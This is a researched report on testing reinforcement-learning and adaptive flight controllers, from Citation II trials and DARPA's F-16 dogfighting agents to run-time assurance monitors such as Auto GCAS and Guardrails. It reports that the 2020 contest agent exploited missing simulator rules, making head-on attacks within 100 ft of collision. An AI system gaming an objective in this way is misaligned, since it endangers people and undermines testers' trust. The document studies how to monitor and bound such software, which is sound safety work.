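The most detailed test record for online reinforcement learning comes from a Cessna Citation II, a business jet that meets the European standard for large aeroplanes. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) call their flights the world's first with online reinforcement learning on an aircraft in that category. Their controller had to make the aircraft follow commanded pitch or roll rates, and it started each trial with no model of the aircraft.

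The software learned in three stages. First, it moved the controls in a set pattern for about 20 seconds and fitted a simple model of how the aircraft responded. It then estimated a weighted sum of the future tracking error and control movement that its actions would lead to, with later values counting for less. Finally, it chose the control movements that would make this sum smallest. In some trials, the team froze the results of each stage before starting the next. In others, all three stages kept running together after the first 20 seconds.

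The model updated 1,000 times a second, and each update multiplied the weight of older pitch data by 0.99593. After a quarter of a second, a measurement counted for only 36% as much as a new one. This lets the controller respond quickly to a change in the aircraft, but in steady flight, data on how the aircraft responds to larger movements soon carry little weight.

**Checks before flight.** The team wrote 15 design specifications and tested 11. It did not test performance in turbulence, the overshoot and speed of the response, engine failure, or handling qualities. The main preparations were:

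| Check | What the team did | What remained untested |
|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | Simulated three speeds from 85 to 105 m/s | Large changes of speed or altitude, which the design cannot handle |
| Learning settings | Varied them by 1% or 10% | Larger changes |
| Errors in the aircraft model | Searched for the worst combination of errors, most of them up to 10%, then retuned the controller for it | Errors as large as serious damage would cause |
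| Flight code | Ran the translated code in simulation | A real-time simulation with the flight hardware, because the aircraft model was not ready |
| Ground test | Connected the controller to the parked aircraft and sent trial commands | The response of an aircraft in moving air |

The speed check showed that tracking was worse at low speed, so the team made the weight on tracking error depend on the pressure of the airflow. The search for model errors was less demanding than it sounds, because a fixed controller might well cope with changes of 10%, and a controller meant to survive damage should face much larger ones.

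**Results in the air.** The team flew 36 trials and marked seven as failing to meet the design specifications.

| Campaign | Trials | Failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | The learned model was reversed (2); oscillation (1); the aircraft left level flight after the learning stage (1) |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | The learning stage was too short, and the aircraft left level flight |
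| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | The flaps moved in steps to 40° and back while the controller was learning |

The reversed models are the most alarming failures, because when a controller has learned the effect of its commands backwards, its corrections make each error worse. This happened on an aircraft with no faults, so the danger came entirely from the learning.

Later trials went much better. The controller gave similar responses in repeated flights, and it worked with the landing gear down and with the flaps already extended. It also kept tracking in all three attempts in which the flaps moved to 15° and back during the trial. But it failed in both attempts in which they moved to 40° and back, although it had worked with the flaps set at 40° from the start. Although there were only two failures, they are important because adaptive control is supposed to handle large changes during flight.

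The 29 successes do not give a failure rate for the final controller, because the team changed the design between campaigns. Total flight time was also short, at little more than an hour if each of the 36 trials lasted about two minutes, like the longer ones in the paper. None of the 15 specifications sets a safety limit, such as a maximum bank angle, so a pass means only that the controller tracked and learned acceptably. Konatala and colleagues leave turbulence, direct tests of fault tolerance and handling qualities to future work.

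### What the FAA's 2016 study found missing

Wilkinson and colleagues, of Honeywell and NASA, examined whether the FAA's existing software standards could cover adaptive systems. They chose a flight controller that would learn in the background and use its new parameters only after a failure or on the pilot's command. They compared this design with the objectives in DO-178C.

They concluded that a developer could not show its safety by following DO-178C alone. Even one adjustable parameter has more possible values than anyone can test, and testers may not know the right output for a given input because it depends on what the software has already learned. Two techniques were missing:

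- a way to divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups, so that one test could represent each group
- a measure of how much of the learned range the tests had covered, like structural coverage for ordinary code

Wilkinson and colleagues also found gaps in the tools for checking the finished program and its running time. They did not finish their comparison with DO-178C, and they recommended trying their approach on a real controller. The newer standards and proposals for machine learning have not closed these gaps.

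They proposed relying less on testing and more on mathematical analysis. Developers would first specify properties such as stability, a maximum learning time and a smooth transition when adaptation starts, then prove that the design has these properties and add monitors to detect when an assumption fails. Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007), in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, had been more doubtful about proof, because it is hard to build a formal model that matches both the adaptive software and its surroundings. The roll example supports their doubt, because its proof is valid but the result can fail to hold if there is a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

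### Do limits on the gains solve the problem?

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping each learned parameter within a range that engineers have verified, and switching to a fallback if it leaves that range. Suppose the target-following aircraft's roll gain cannot exceed 1.5. If the ice falls off suddenly, a command to roll at 10° per second produces a roll of at most 15° per second instead of 20°. But while the ice is there, the same command produces only 7.5° per second, so the limit halves the benefit of adapting.

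A limit on the gain also does not stop it from swinging back and forth within its range. A feedback system can be stable at every fixed gain and still become unstable when the gain changes, so testing the controller at each fixed gain is not enough. Developers would also need to limit how fast the gain changes, which slows the recovery from damage.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that switching abruptly from the adaptive controller to the conventional fallback could upset the aircraft, and that for some adaptive controllers it may be infeasible to set limits or provide a fallback at all. The fallback also cannot help if the aircraft is so badly damaged that only the adaptive controller can fly it.

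Alexander and colleagues suggest limiting the motion of the whole aircraft instead of individual control surfaces. A damaged aircraft might need an unusually large rudder movement to fly straight, which a rudder limit would prevent but a bank angle limit would allow as long as the aircraft stayed level. Limiting the aircraft's motion seems better, but the monitor then has to predict where the aircraft is heading, and damage makes that prediction less accurate.

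They also propose a clear standard for the overall argument: an adaptive controller should be at least as safe as a conventional one. It should behave much the same on a healthy aircraft and save some damaged aircraft that would otherwise crash. This standard is sensible but very hard to demonstrate. Suppose damage that defeats a conventional controller occurs once in 10 million flight hours, and adaptation saves half of those aircraft. Adaptation then prevents one crash per 20 million hours, so it must cause crashes on healthy aircraft less often than that. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flying alone would take about 60 million hours without a crash caused by adaptation.

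Keeping adaptation off until something breaks would greatly reduce the time in which it could harm a healthy aircraft. The developer would still have to show that false alarms are rare and that the software learns fast enough once it is on. The Citation's controller needed about 20 seconds of deliberate control movements before it could start tracking commands. Learning in the background avoids that wait, but when damage occurs, the software has learned only how the undamaged aircraft behaves.

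## Flight experiments with software trained beforehand

When developers train a controller and freeze it before take-off, it does not change in flight, so testers know which version they are flying and can fly it again. They can also reject most bad versions before flight. In the best-known tests of this kind, trained software has flown F-16 fighters in practice combat.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

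Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how a developer brings a trained controller, or agent, to flight in three stages. The agent first flies in a detailed simulator. Engineers then run hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the agent runs on real aircraft hardware while the flight is still simulated. These tests can reveal problems that a pure simulation hides, such as a command that reaches the elevator a tenth of a second late. The agent flies the aircraft only after these tests.

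Simulation also makes it easier to compare candidates. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, took agents from three companies into flight tests. According to Aerospace America, the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University supplied another agent as a benchmark. Choosing an agent by its score risks selecting the one that is best at whatever the score measures, which may not be reliability or safety.

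### The 2020 contest

In 2020 DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest to prepare for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. Eight teams had spent less than a year training agents to fly simulated F-16s in dogfights within visual range. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that an agent from the small company Heron Systems defeated the other seven and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the runner-up also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

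Heron's agent would turn straight towards its opponent, fire its gun head-on and veer away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that it sometimes came within 100 ft of a collision. In training, pilots normally have to stay at least 500 ft apart and may not attack each other head-on. These rules prevent accidents and reflect real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Nothing in the contest stopped the agent from breaking them, and it scored 213 kills against other agents for 16 losses.

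The simulation made the tactic easier than it would be in the air. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft (Aviation Today, 2020). If two aircraft close at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 ft per second, a position reading a tenth of a second old is wrong by 176 ft, more than the distance by which Heron's agent sometimes missed. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, later told reporters that the simulations also had no rules against overloading the airframe.

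Heron's agent was the best at the task, so a tester who looked only at the score would have chosen it to fly first. That choice would have been reasonable for reliability, but the same record contained clear evidence that the agent would fly dangerously close to other aircraft.

### The X-62A and its safety trips

DARPA and the Air Force moved the programme to the X-62A VISTA, the modified two-seat F-16 used in the Have Leash study. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used the aircraft for more than two decades. An upgrade in 2022 gave it enough computing power to run trained agents.

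The upgrade did not change the aircraft's safety trips. According to The Air Current, they date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the agent at any time. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) describes the automatic monitor as quad-redundant, meaning it has four parallel channels, so a single fault should not disable it.

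Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a limit trips, the situation still looks bad at first and then slowly improves. The limits therefore have to leave room for the recovery, as the barrier function for the 1,000 ft floor does.

The trips let testers fly software they don't yet trust. Gray calls the agents "completely unproven robots", but he says every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said the safety features allowed "elevated technical risk". These statements are compatible because a new agent may be much more likely to fail without making the crew more likely to get hurt.

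The trips also save time. An official quoted in Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* says that engineers could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. Because the aircraft's protection does not depend on the agent, changing the agent does not require a new safety case for the whole aircraft. Testers have also tried other protective software on the X-62A, including Guardrails, a monitor that completed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

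### The flights of 2022 and 2023

Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from ACE and an Air Force Research Laboratory programme flew the X-62A on 12 test flights. The agents fought simulated opponents, ACE's in dogfights and the laboratory's at longer range. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* reports a total of more than 17 flight hours. Hefron said that the team had no major issues but saw some differences from the simulations.

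ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The flights therefore tested a series of different controllers. The line count may understate how much the software changed, because retraining a network can alter every weight without altering a line of code.

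In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking, and finally approached the other aircraft nose to nose. The two came as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds on a collision course. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, has said that even the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act, and the aircraft then needs time to turn. A safety pilot could do little at that range, so the rules had to keep the aircraft safe before they got that close.

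To enforce those rules, the team added the missing structural limits before live flights began. It trained the agents by reinforcement learning and moved them to live flight only once simulations showed them to be routinely safe. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connects the agents to the aircraft, included training rules and safety protocols in it, and monitored compliance before flights. The Department of Defense said that the team had to devise new methods for this because formal verification was not yet available for such agents.

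Valpiani reported that the agents broke none of the training rules during the campaign. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets out rules of this kind for human crews. The published accounts don't make clear whether the agents had learned to obey the rules or whether other software prevented violations. If other software prevented them, the clean record is mostly evidence about that software.

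Kohler adds that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes Hefron as saying that the pilots had not taken control from the agents in the earlier flights either. The magazine says all 21 flights took place before the dogfights, so the total number of flights may be higher than the Air Force's figure. Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified.

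The absence of violations is not enough evidence to conclude, as FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* does, that the software "flew just as safely as a human pilot". By the 3/n rule, 21 flights without a violation are compatible with a violation on up to 14% of flights, even if every flight had used the same agent. A comparison would also require data on how often human pilots break the rules in similar fights.

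### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

The early X-62A tests left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents. It also describes testing reinforcement-learning agents as slow.

The Air Force addressed the first of these gaps in April 2026, in a test called HAVE HEAT. An infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed its measurements to an agent, which steered the X-62A to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin (2026), which supplied the sensor and the agent, says the aircraft made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights.

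The company does not give the number of attempts. If there were 27, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11%, but if there were 40, the agent succeeded only 68% of the time. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's account, gives no count of successes or interventions. It reports that engineers completed the ground tests within three months, and that a parallel programme tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

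Engineers still change the agents quickly. In another set of X-62A flights, an agent practised evading missiles. Lockheed Martin said its engineers tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field (The Aviationist, 2026).

In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, modified under the VENOM programme. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that pilots first flew the modified aircraft in June to check the new equipment, and the agent took control about a month later. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can use a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the modification left the jet's core software unchanged.

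VENOM should let testers collect more flight hours than a single research aircraft can provide, and test several agents flying together. But DARPA's announcement mentions only the pilot's switch, not automatic trips like those on the X-62A. If the modified F-16s lack these trips, an agent safe enough to test on the X-62A may not be safe enough to test on them. DARPA has not published any results from the flights.

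### A helicopter that chooses where to land

A much more detailed record comes from tests of a helicopter built to deliver supplies to US Marines. Aurora Flight Sciences fitted a UH-1 with a laser scanner and software that chose a landing site and landed there. Programmers wrote this software by hand, so the tests provide little evidence of how trained networks fail. They are useful here because Costello, Jewell and Xu publish both the pass criteria and the test pilot's objections in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*.

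Costello and colleagues divided 21 flights from 2017 and 2018 into two groups. They treated six scripted flights in Virginia as a developmental test, which asks whether a system meets its contract. To pass, the software had to:

- make at least 25 autonomous landings with no safety problems
- choose sites with enough clear space and a slope of less than 3°, half the helicopter's actual limit
- detect a case 18 inches in size
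- abandon the approach and fly an escape route if something entered the site
- give the safety pilot no cause to abort an approach for breaking a requirement

Testers placed cases around the landing area and drove a golf cart into it during approaches. The software made 33 landings and met every criterion. However, Costello and colleagues chose the figure of 25 after the flights, for their own research, so it was not a target set in advance.

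The other 15 flights supported a Marine exercise in the Californian desert and served as an operational test, which checks whether a system can do its real job. The software made 46 landings, including one in dust thick enough to hide the ground from a pilot. (The flight-by-flight figures add up to 47.) But it treated any obstacle 11 inches high as a danger, including tumbleweeds that the helicopter's downwash would have blown away. On the first flight it rejected two of four sites, though the pilot thought the helicopter could have landed.

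On another flight, Marines had laid out sandbags to mark where they wanted the helicopter to land. The software classified them as an obstruction and chose a different spot, so the pilot landed by hand. He did the same when shrubs kept the software from landing to deliver water that troops needed. Senior naval officers who certify helicopter commanders agreed unanimously that the software could not be trusted with a commander's decisions, and Costello and colleagues judged it unsuitable for the mission.

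### What the published results contain

| Test | Task success | Rule or limit violations | Pilot interventions | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Agents flew combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents on 12 flights | Airspace boundaries kept | None, by Hefron's account of the flights before the dogfights | Scores for each agent; number of safety trips |
| X-62A dogfights, from September 2023 | Classified | No training-rule violations | None | Number of dogfights; number of safety trips |
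| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | No figure | No figure | Attempts; failures; number of safety trips |
| VENOM F-16, 2026 | An agent controlled the aircraft in flight | No figure | No figure | Number of AI-controlled flights; all test results |
| Helicopter, scripted flights | 33 landings in six flights | No contract requirement broken | On at least two flights; none counted as an abort | Total number of takeovers |
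| Helicopter, field exercise | 46 landings in 15 flights | No decision judged unsafe | At least two; none counted as an abort | Total number of takeovers |

The most important missing figure for the fighter tests is the number of safety trips. Even if pilots never used their switch, the automatic system may have disengaged an agent before the pilot saw any need to.

### Should an intervention count as a failure?

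When a pilot and safety trips stand behind the software, a flight without harm is evidence about all of them together. Suppose an agent heads for a dangerous limit on 10% of its flights, and the trips and the pilot between them stop 99% of these incidents. The probability of harm per flight is then

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

and the chance of 100 flights without harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A far better agent would probably produce the same clean record. The difference would show up in the interventions, because the dangerous agent would need about ten of them in 100 flights. If the company then put it in an aircraft with no backups, it would head for a limit on one flight in ten with nothing to stop it.

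Whether an intervention is a failure depends on why it happened and on what the tester is measuring. The helicopter flights provide examples:

| Why the pilot took over | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen spot was too close to people on the ground | Failure | Possible failure, depending on the distance |
| Shrubs kept the software from using a good site | Failure | No failure |
| The software avoided sandbags that marked the intended spot | Failure | No failure |
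| Senior officers were waiting to see the helicopter, and the pilot wanted to land nearer | No failure, because nobody had given the software this task | No failure |

Costello and colleagues counted a takeover as an abort only if it was for a broken requirement or a safety problem, so they recorded no aborts in any of these cases and the landing record looks perfect. If the two field takeovers and the two rejected sites count as failures, the software succeeded in at most 46 of 50 cases, or 92%.

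The site near people also shows why testers should investigate an intervention even when the software broke no rule. The site met every requirement, and only the pilot's discomfort revealed that the requirements were incomplete, as they had been at Warsaw.

Flights are hardest to score when the pilot takes over just before the aircraft reaches a limit, because nobody then sees what the software would have done. Suppose the target-following company puts a safety pilot aboard for 100 sorties, and the pilot takes over twice as the aircraft sinks towards the floor. The upper bound on the controller's rate of floor violations is about 3% if it would have recovered both times, and about 6% if it would have recovered neither time. The company can replay both descents in simulation, but until it has good evidence that the controller would have recovered, the cautious choice is to count them as safety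 failures.

If every intervention counts as a failure, pilots may wait too long to take over, and engineers may be tempted to loosen the trips. It is safer to let pilots intervene freely, record the reason and the aircraft's state each time, and have someone else score the interventions afterwards.

Testers can also arrange flights so that they don't have to intervene. The target-following company could fly 2,000 ft higher than usual and subtract 2,000 ft from the height reading it gives the controller. If the controller then descended through what it read as its minimum height, the aircraft would really be at 3,000 ft, and the pilot could watch whether it recovered. This wouldn't reproduce low flight exactly, because the air is thinner higher up and the ground looks different to a camera. ACE's simulated opponents offered a similar advantage, since an agent that flew too close to one could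 not collide with it.

### The case for going in steps

Testers argue that they have to fly these agents to find out how inaccurate the simulator is, and that they should do so where a mistake would do little harm. Each flight gives them data to correct the simulator and retrain the agent before they try something harder. Dogfighting suits this approach because its rules are well established, so testers can recognise a violation. Hefron estimated that the X-62A had brought full-scale flight tests of such software forward by at least a year.

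This is a convincing way to develop software. Without the steps, the team would have had to either trust the simulator or never fly, and the 2020 contest showed what an agent could learn from a simulator alone.

The method is weaker as proof that the software is safe. Testing in steps gives a warning if danger grows gradually, as it does when two aircraft fly closer and closer together, but not if the agent fails only at one particular combination of speed and angle. Testers value quick updates, but each one replaces the version they have evidence about. A programme could use its early flights to improve the agent, then freeze it and repeat the whole series of steps, counting only the second series towards a failure rate.

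The Air Force's planned combat drones require removing the safety pilot, which is a much larger step than any in the series. One of these drones, the YFQ-42A, has already crashed. Before removing the pilot, testers would want a long run of flights with the frozen agent in which neither the pilot nor a trip had to act. After 300 such flights, the upper limit on the rate of needed interventions would be 1% per flight.

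## Tests of monitors that can overrule the software

An aircraft with nobody aboard has no safety pilot to take over when its controller flies it toward a limit. Engineers can add a second, simpler program to do this, a design called run-time assurance. The main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully check, flies the aircraft most of the time. A monitor keeps comparing the aircraft's state with its limits. A switching rule defines when a limit is too close, and the monitor then hands control to a fallback controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as levelling the wings and climbing. The X-62A's safety trips work this way, with the pilot as the final fallback.

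### From Simplex to an industry standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to 1998, when Seto and others proposed the Simplex architecture. In 2001 Sha applied it to aircraft and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM International later adopted it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) covered only uncrewed aircraft. Its replacement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and allows a human to be either the main controller or the fallback.

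The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the assurance level that the hazard assessment sets for the whole function, but the main controller need not. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a rule that, wherever the main controller may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a fallback must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If the target-following aircraft cannot outclimb the walls of a narrow valley, its fallback doesn't work there, so the company has to keep the aircraft out of such valleys or build a better fallback.

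Testers examine the main controller mostly for reliability, such as how often it keeps the vehicle in range, while the safety argument depends mostly on the monitor and fallback. Suppose the main controller heads for the floor once in 1,000 flight hours, and the company wants fewer than one floor violation in 10 million hours. The monitor and fallback may then fail on at most one demand in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30,000 demands without a failure, whereas showing the overall violation rate through ordinary flying would take 30 million hours. Testers can create the demands by commanding one descent after another.

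The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's failures are independent of the controller's. Suppose a frozen altimeter causes one in ten of the controller's bad descents, and the monitor reads the same altimeter. The monitor then misses at least a tenth of the bad descents, and the aircraft goes below the floor about once in 10,000 hours. Safety also depends on how often the main controller fails. If it headed for the floor every ten hours, the monitor and fallback would have to be 100 times better than in the first calculation for the same level of safety.

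The design saves little work at the start. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) planned the certification of a hypothetical air taxi with automatic landing. They counted 880 software assurance activities by the conventional route and 848 with run-time assurance, a saving of about 4%. Updates bring a larger saving, because engineers can change the main controller without changing the monitor. In one scenario, this reduced the work up to sevenfold. However, Peterson and colleagues had not measured the effort of setting the monitor's boundaries, which they expect to be substantial, and they list validating those boundaries as further research.

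### How high the monitor has to act

Suppose the target-following aircraft is descending at 100 ft per second towards its 1,000 ft floor. The fallback takes 0.5 seconds to have any effect, and then slows the descent by 32 ft per second every second. The aircraft loses

100 × 0.5 = 50 ft during the delay

100² ÷ (2 × 32) ≈ 156 ft during the pull-up

so the monitor has to act by about 1,206 ft. The pull-up needs about 2 g of lift, 1 g to hold the aircraft up and another to slow its descent.

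A monitor that checks the height only at intervals has to act earlier, because the main controller can make things worse before the next check. Peterson and colleagues define three nested regions to account for this. The table shows these regions for the same descent, assuming one check per second and a main controller that can steepen the descent by up to 10 ft per second every second.

| Region | Condition | Height at 100 ft/s |
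|---|---|---|
| Type I | The aircraft is within its limits | 1,000 ft or more |
| Type II | If the fallback took over now, the aircraft would stay within its limits | 1,206 ft or more |
| Type III | The aircraft will still be in the Type II region at the next check, whatever the main controller commands | 1,349 ft or more |

The last figure allows for the aircraft falling 105 ft before the next check, when it would be descending at 110 ft per second. Recovery then takes another 244 ft (55 + 189). A monitor that checks 20 times a second could wait until about 1,213 ft to intervene, so checking more often makes it interfere much less.

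Testers have to measure the delay and the strength of the pull-up in the worst conditions the company allows. If a heavily loaded aircraft can pull up at only 16 ft/s², the recovery takes 362 ft and a monitor set for 1,206 ft acts far too late.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) monitors for this hazard while a human pilot acts as the main controller.

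*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes how the software works. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over at the last moment that still allows a recovery. This is the same as the 1,206 ft calculation, except that it uses real terrain instead of a flat floor.

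The designers ranked their requirements:

1. Do no harm. The system may take over only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions.

The system's purpose comes last because needed interventions are very rare. Suppose a pilot is about to hit the ground once in 200,000 flight hours, while healthy pilots fly close to the terrain about once an hour. If the system takes over needlessly on one in 1,000 of those close passes, it makes 200 needless interventions for every needed one. Any harm from needless interventions could then outweigh the lives saved, and pilots who find them disruptive can switch the system off.

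Testers had to find out what pilots consider a needless intervention. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots flew at terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The time between that comfort limit and the last moment for a successful recovery is the "nuisance budget", and the collision avoidance system has to act within it. Testers measured it in seconds because the distance an aircraft covers in a given time depends on its speed. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft closing on a hill covers 450 ft at 300 ft per second and 1,350 ft at 900 ft per second.

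Skoog's plan for the dives to test collision avoidance was similar. Testers simulated every dive first, then set up the early dives so that the crew would still have at least four seconds to recover by hand if the system did nothing. For selected dives they reduced this margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure on 103 flights, in testing that ended in 2010. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.18% per recovery in conditions like those tested. At 16 recoveries a flight, testers would need about 1,850 flights to reach the 30,000 demands in the earlier example. That is a lot of flying, but far more practical than 30 million hours.

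The system's record in service is harder to judge. By 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had four confirmed saves. Defence Blog quotes an undated Lockheed Martin count of ten pilots and nine aircraft saved. In one case, Edwards Air Force Base reports, a trainee passed out under high g and survived because the system flew the recovery. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, so the total has probably risen since that count.

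These counts of saves show that the system saves lives, but without a count of misses, they don't show how often it fails to. Some misses are likely even if nothing malfunctions, because the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident in the historical record.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. They also warn that a pilot who trusts it too much might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The 98% figure came from accidents among pilots who flew without such protection, so it would no longer apply if the protection changed how pilots fly.

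Pilots also wanted to be able to overrule the system. Testers of an earlier version let them do so at any time, but NLR quotes Skoog as saying that "even the slightest override" in the wrong direction took the aircraft through the minimum altitude. The production system still has an override so that pilots can stop a mistaken intervention, but a disoriented pilot can also use it to stop one that is needed.

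### Guardrails

Auto GCAS switches completely from the pilot's commands to the recovery commands. Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen, Molnar and Ames tested on the X-62A in September 2024, instead blends the two gradually. Their paper, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, gives the mathematics and the flight results.

**The implicit safe set.** The designers first choose a safety function h, which is zero or more when the aircraft is within its limits. For the 1,000 ft floor, h is the height minus 1,000 ft. They also choose a fallback manoeuvre. From the aircraft's present state x, the computer simulates that manoeuvre for T seconds and calculates

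h_I(x) = the smaller of (lowest h along the manoeuvre) and (h_b at its end)

The second term, h_b, is zero or more only if the manoeuvre ends in a state that the fallback can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. The safe set consists of every state in which h_I is zero or more. The set is "implicit" because nobody has to write out its boundary, and the computer only needs to check the aircraft's current state.

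**The blending formula.** The command that reaches the aircraft is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_I))

where β sets how abruptly the fallback gains control. For the target-following aircraft descending at 100 ft per second, with β = 0.02 per foot and the fallback from the earlier example, the shares are:

| Height | Lowest point of a recovery starting now | h_I | Fallback's share, λ |
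|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 1,294 ft | 294 ft | 0.3% |
| 1,300 ft | 1,094 ft | 94 ft | 15% |
| 1,250 ft | 1,044 ft | 44 ft | 41% |
| 1,206 ft | 1,000 ft | 0 ft | 100% |

The fallback has full control at the boundary of the safe set, and by the definition of that set, its manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within the limits. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that, in their model, the aircraft never leaves the safe set, whatever the pilot commands.

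**The flights.** The team flew 14 test points on five flights. The fallback was a level 180° turn, which keeps the aircraft inside a geofence (a boundary on the map) without changing its height. Pilots deliberately attacked the limits:

| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limit; the measured g exceeded it by fractions of a g |
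| Floor of 18,700 ft and ceiling of 22,700 ft | Tried to push through each | The aircraft stayed inside, but bounced gently while the pilot pushed against the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew along the fence |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both together, about 5° nose down | The aircraft banked away and pitched up; the pilot then took over, which ended the test |
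| All three kinds, except the ceiling | Attacked repeatedly, once in a 10-minute test | The geofence and floor held; the g limit had slight overshoots |

The team reports success on all 14 points, although some had a negative robustness value under a strict reading of the g limit. This happened because Guardrails used a shortcut. It limited the commanded g and relied on the aircraft to follow without overshooting, as the model predicted, but the real aircraft overshot. A slightly lower limit on the command would probably fix this. The bouncing came from λ rising and falling as the pilot pushed down and the fallback pushed back. A stronger fallback, or a blending formula that took more control from the pilot near the limit, would reduce it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Guardrails also began to act well above the floor, earlier than necessary.

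The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points along the flight path. Wind could matter a lot at a geofence. An aircraft flying at 600 ft per second in a 60° bank takes about 17 seconds to turn through 90°. In that time, a wind of 50 ft per second towards the fence would carry it about 850 ft further than the model predicts. The real flight tests succeeded despite this simplification, but they were a single series flown within two weeks, so they covered little variation in weather. A company could add the measured wind to the prediction or put the software's fence well inside the real one.

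A human flew every test, although the team presents Guardrails as a supervisor for AI as well. This makes little difference to the proof, which allows for almost any command. In practice, though, an agent could find combinations of speed, bank and timing that a pilot would not try. It may also respond badly when the monitor takes over if it has never trained with it. For example, a controller that responds to a growing error by commanding a steeper descent would keep pushing against the floor. Testers would need to repeat the attacks with the agent itself, preferably after searching in simulation for the commands that bring the aircraft closest to the limits.

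### Monitors for camera networks and uncertain aircraft

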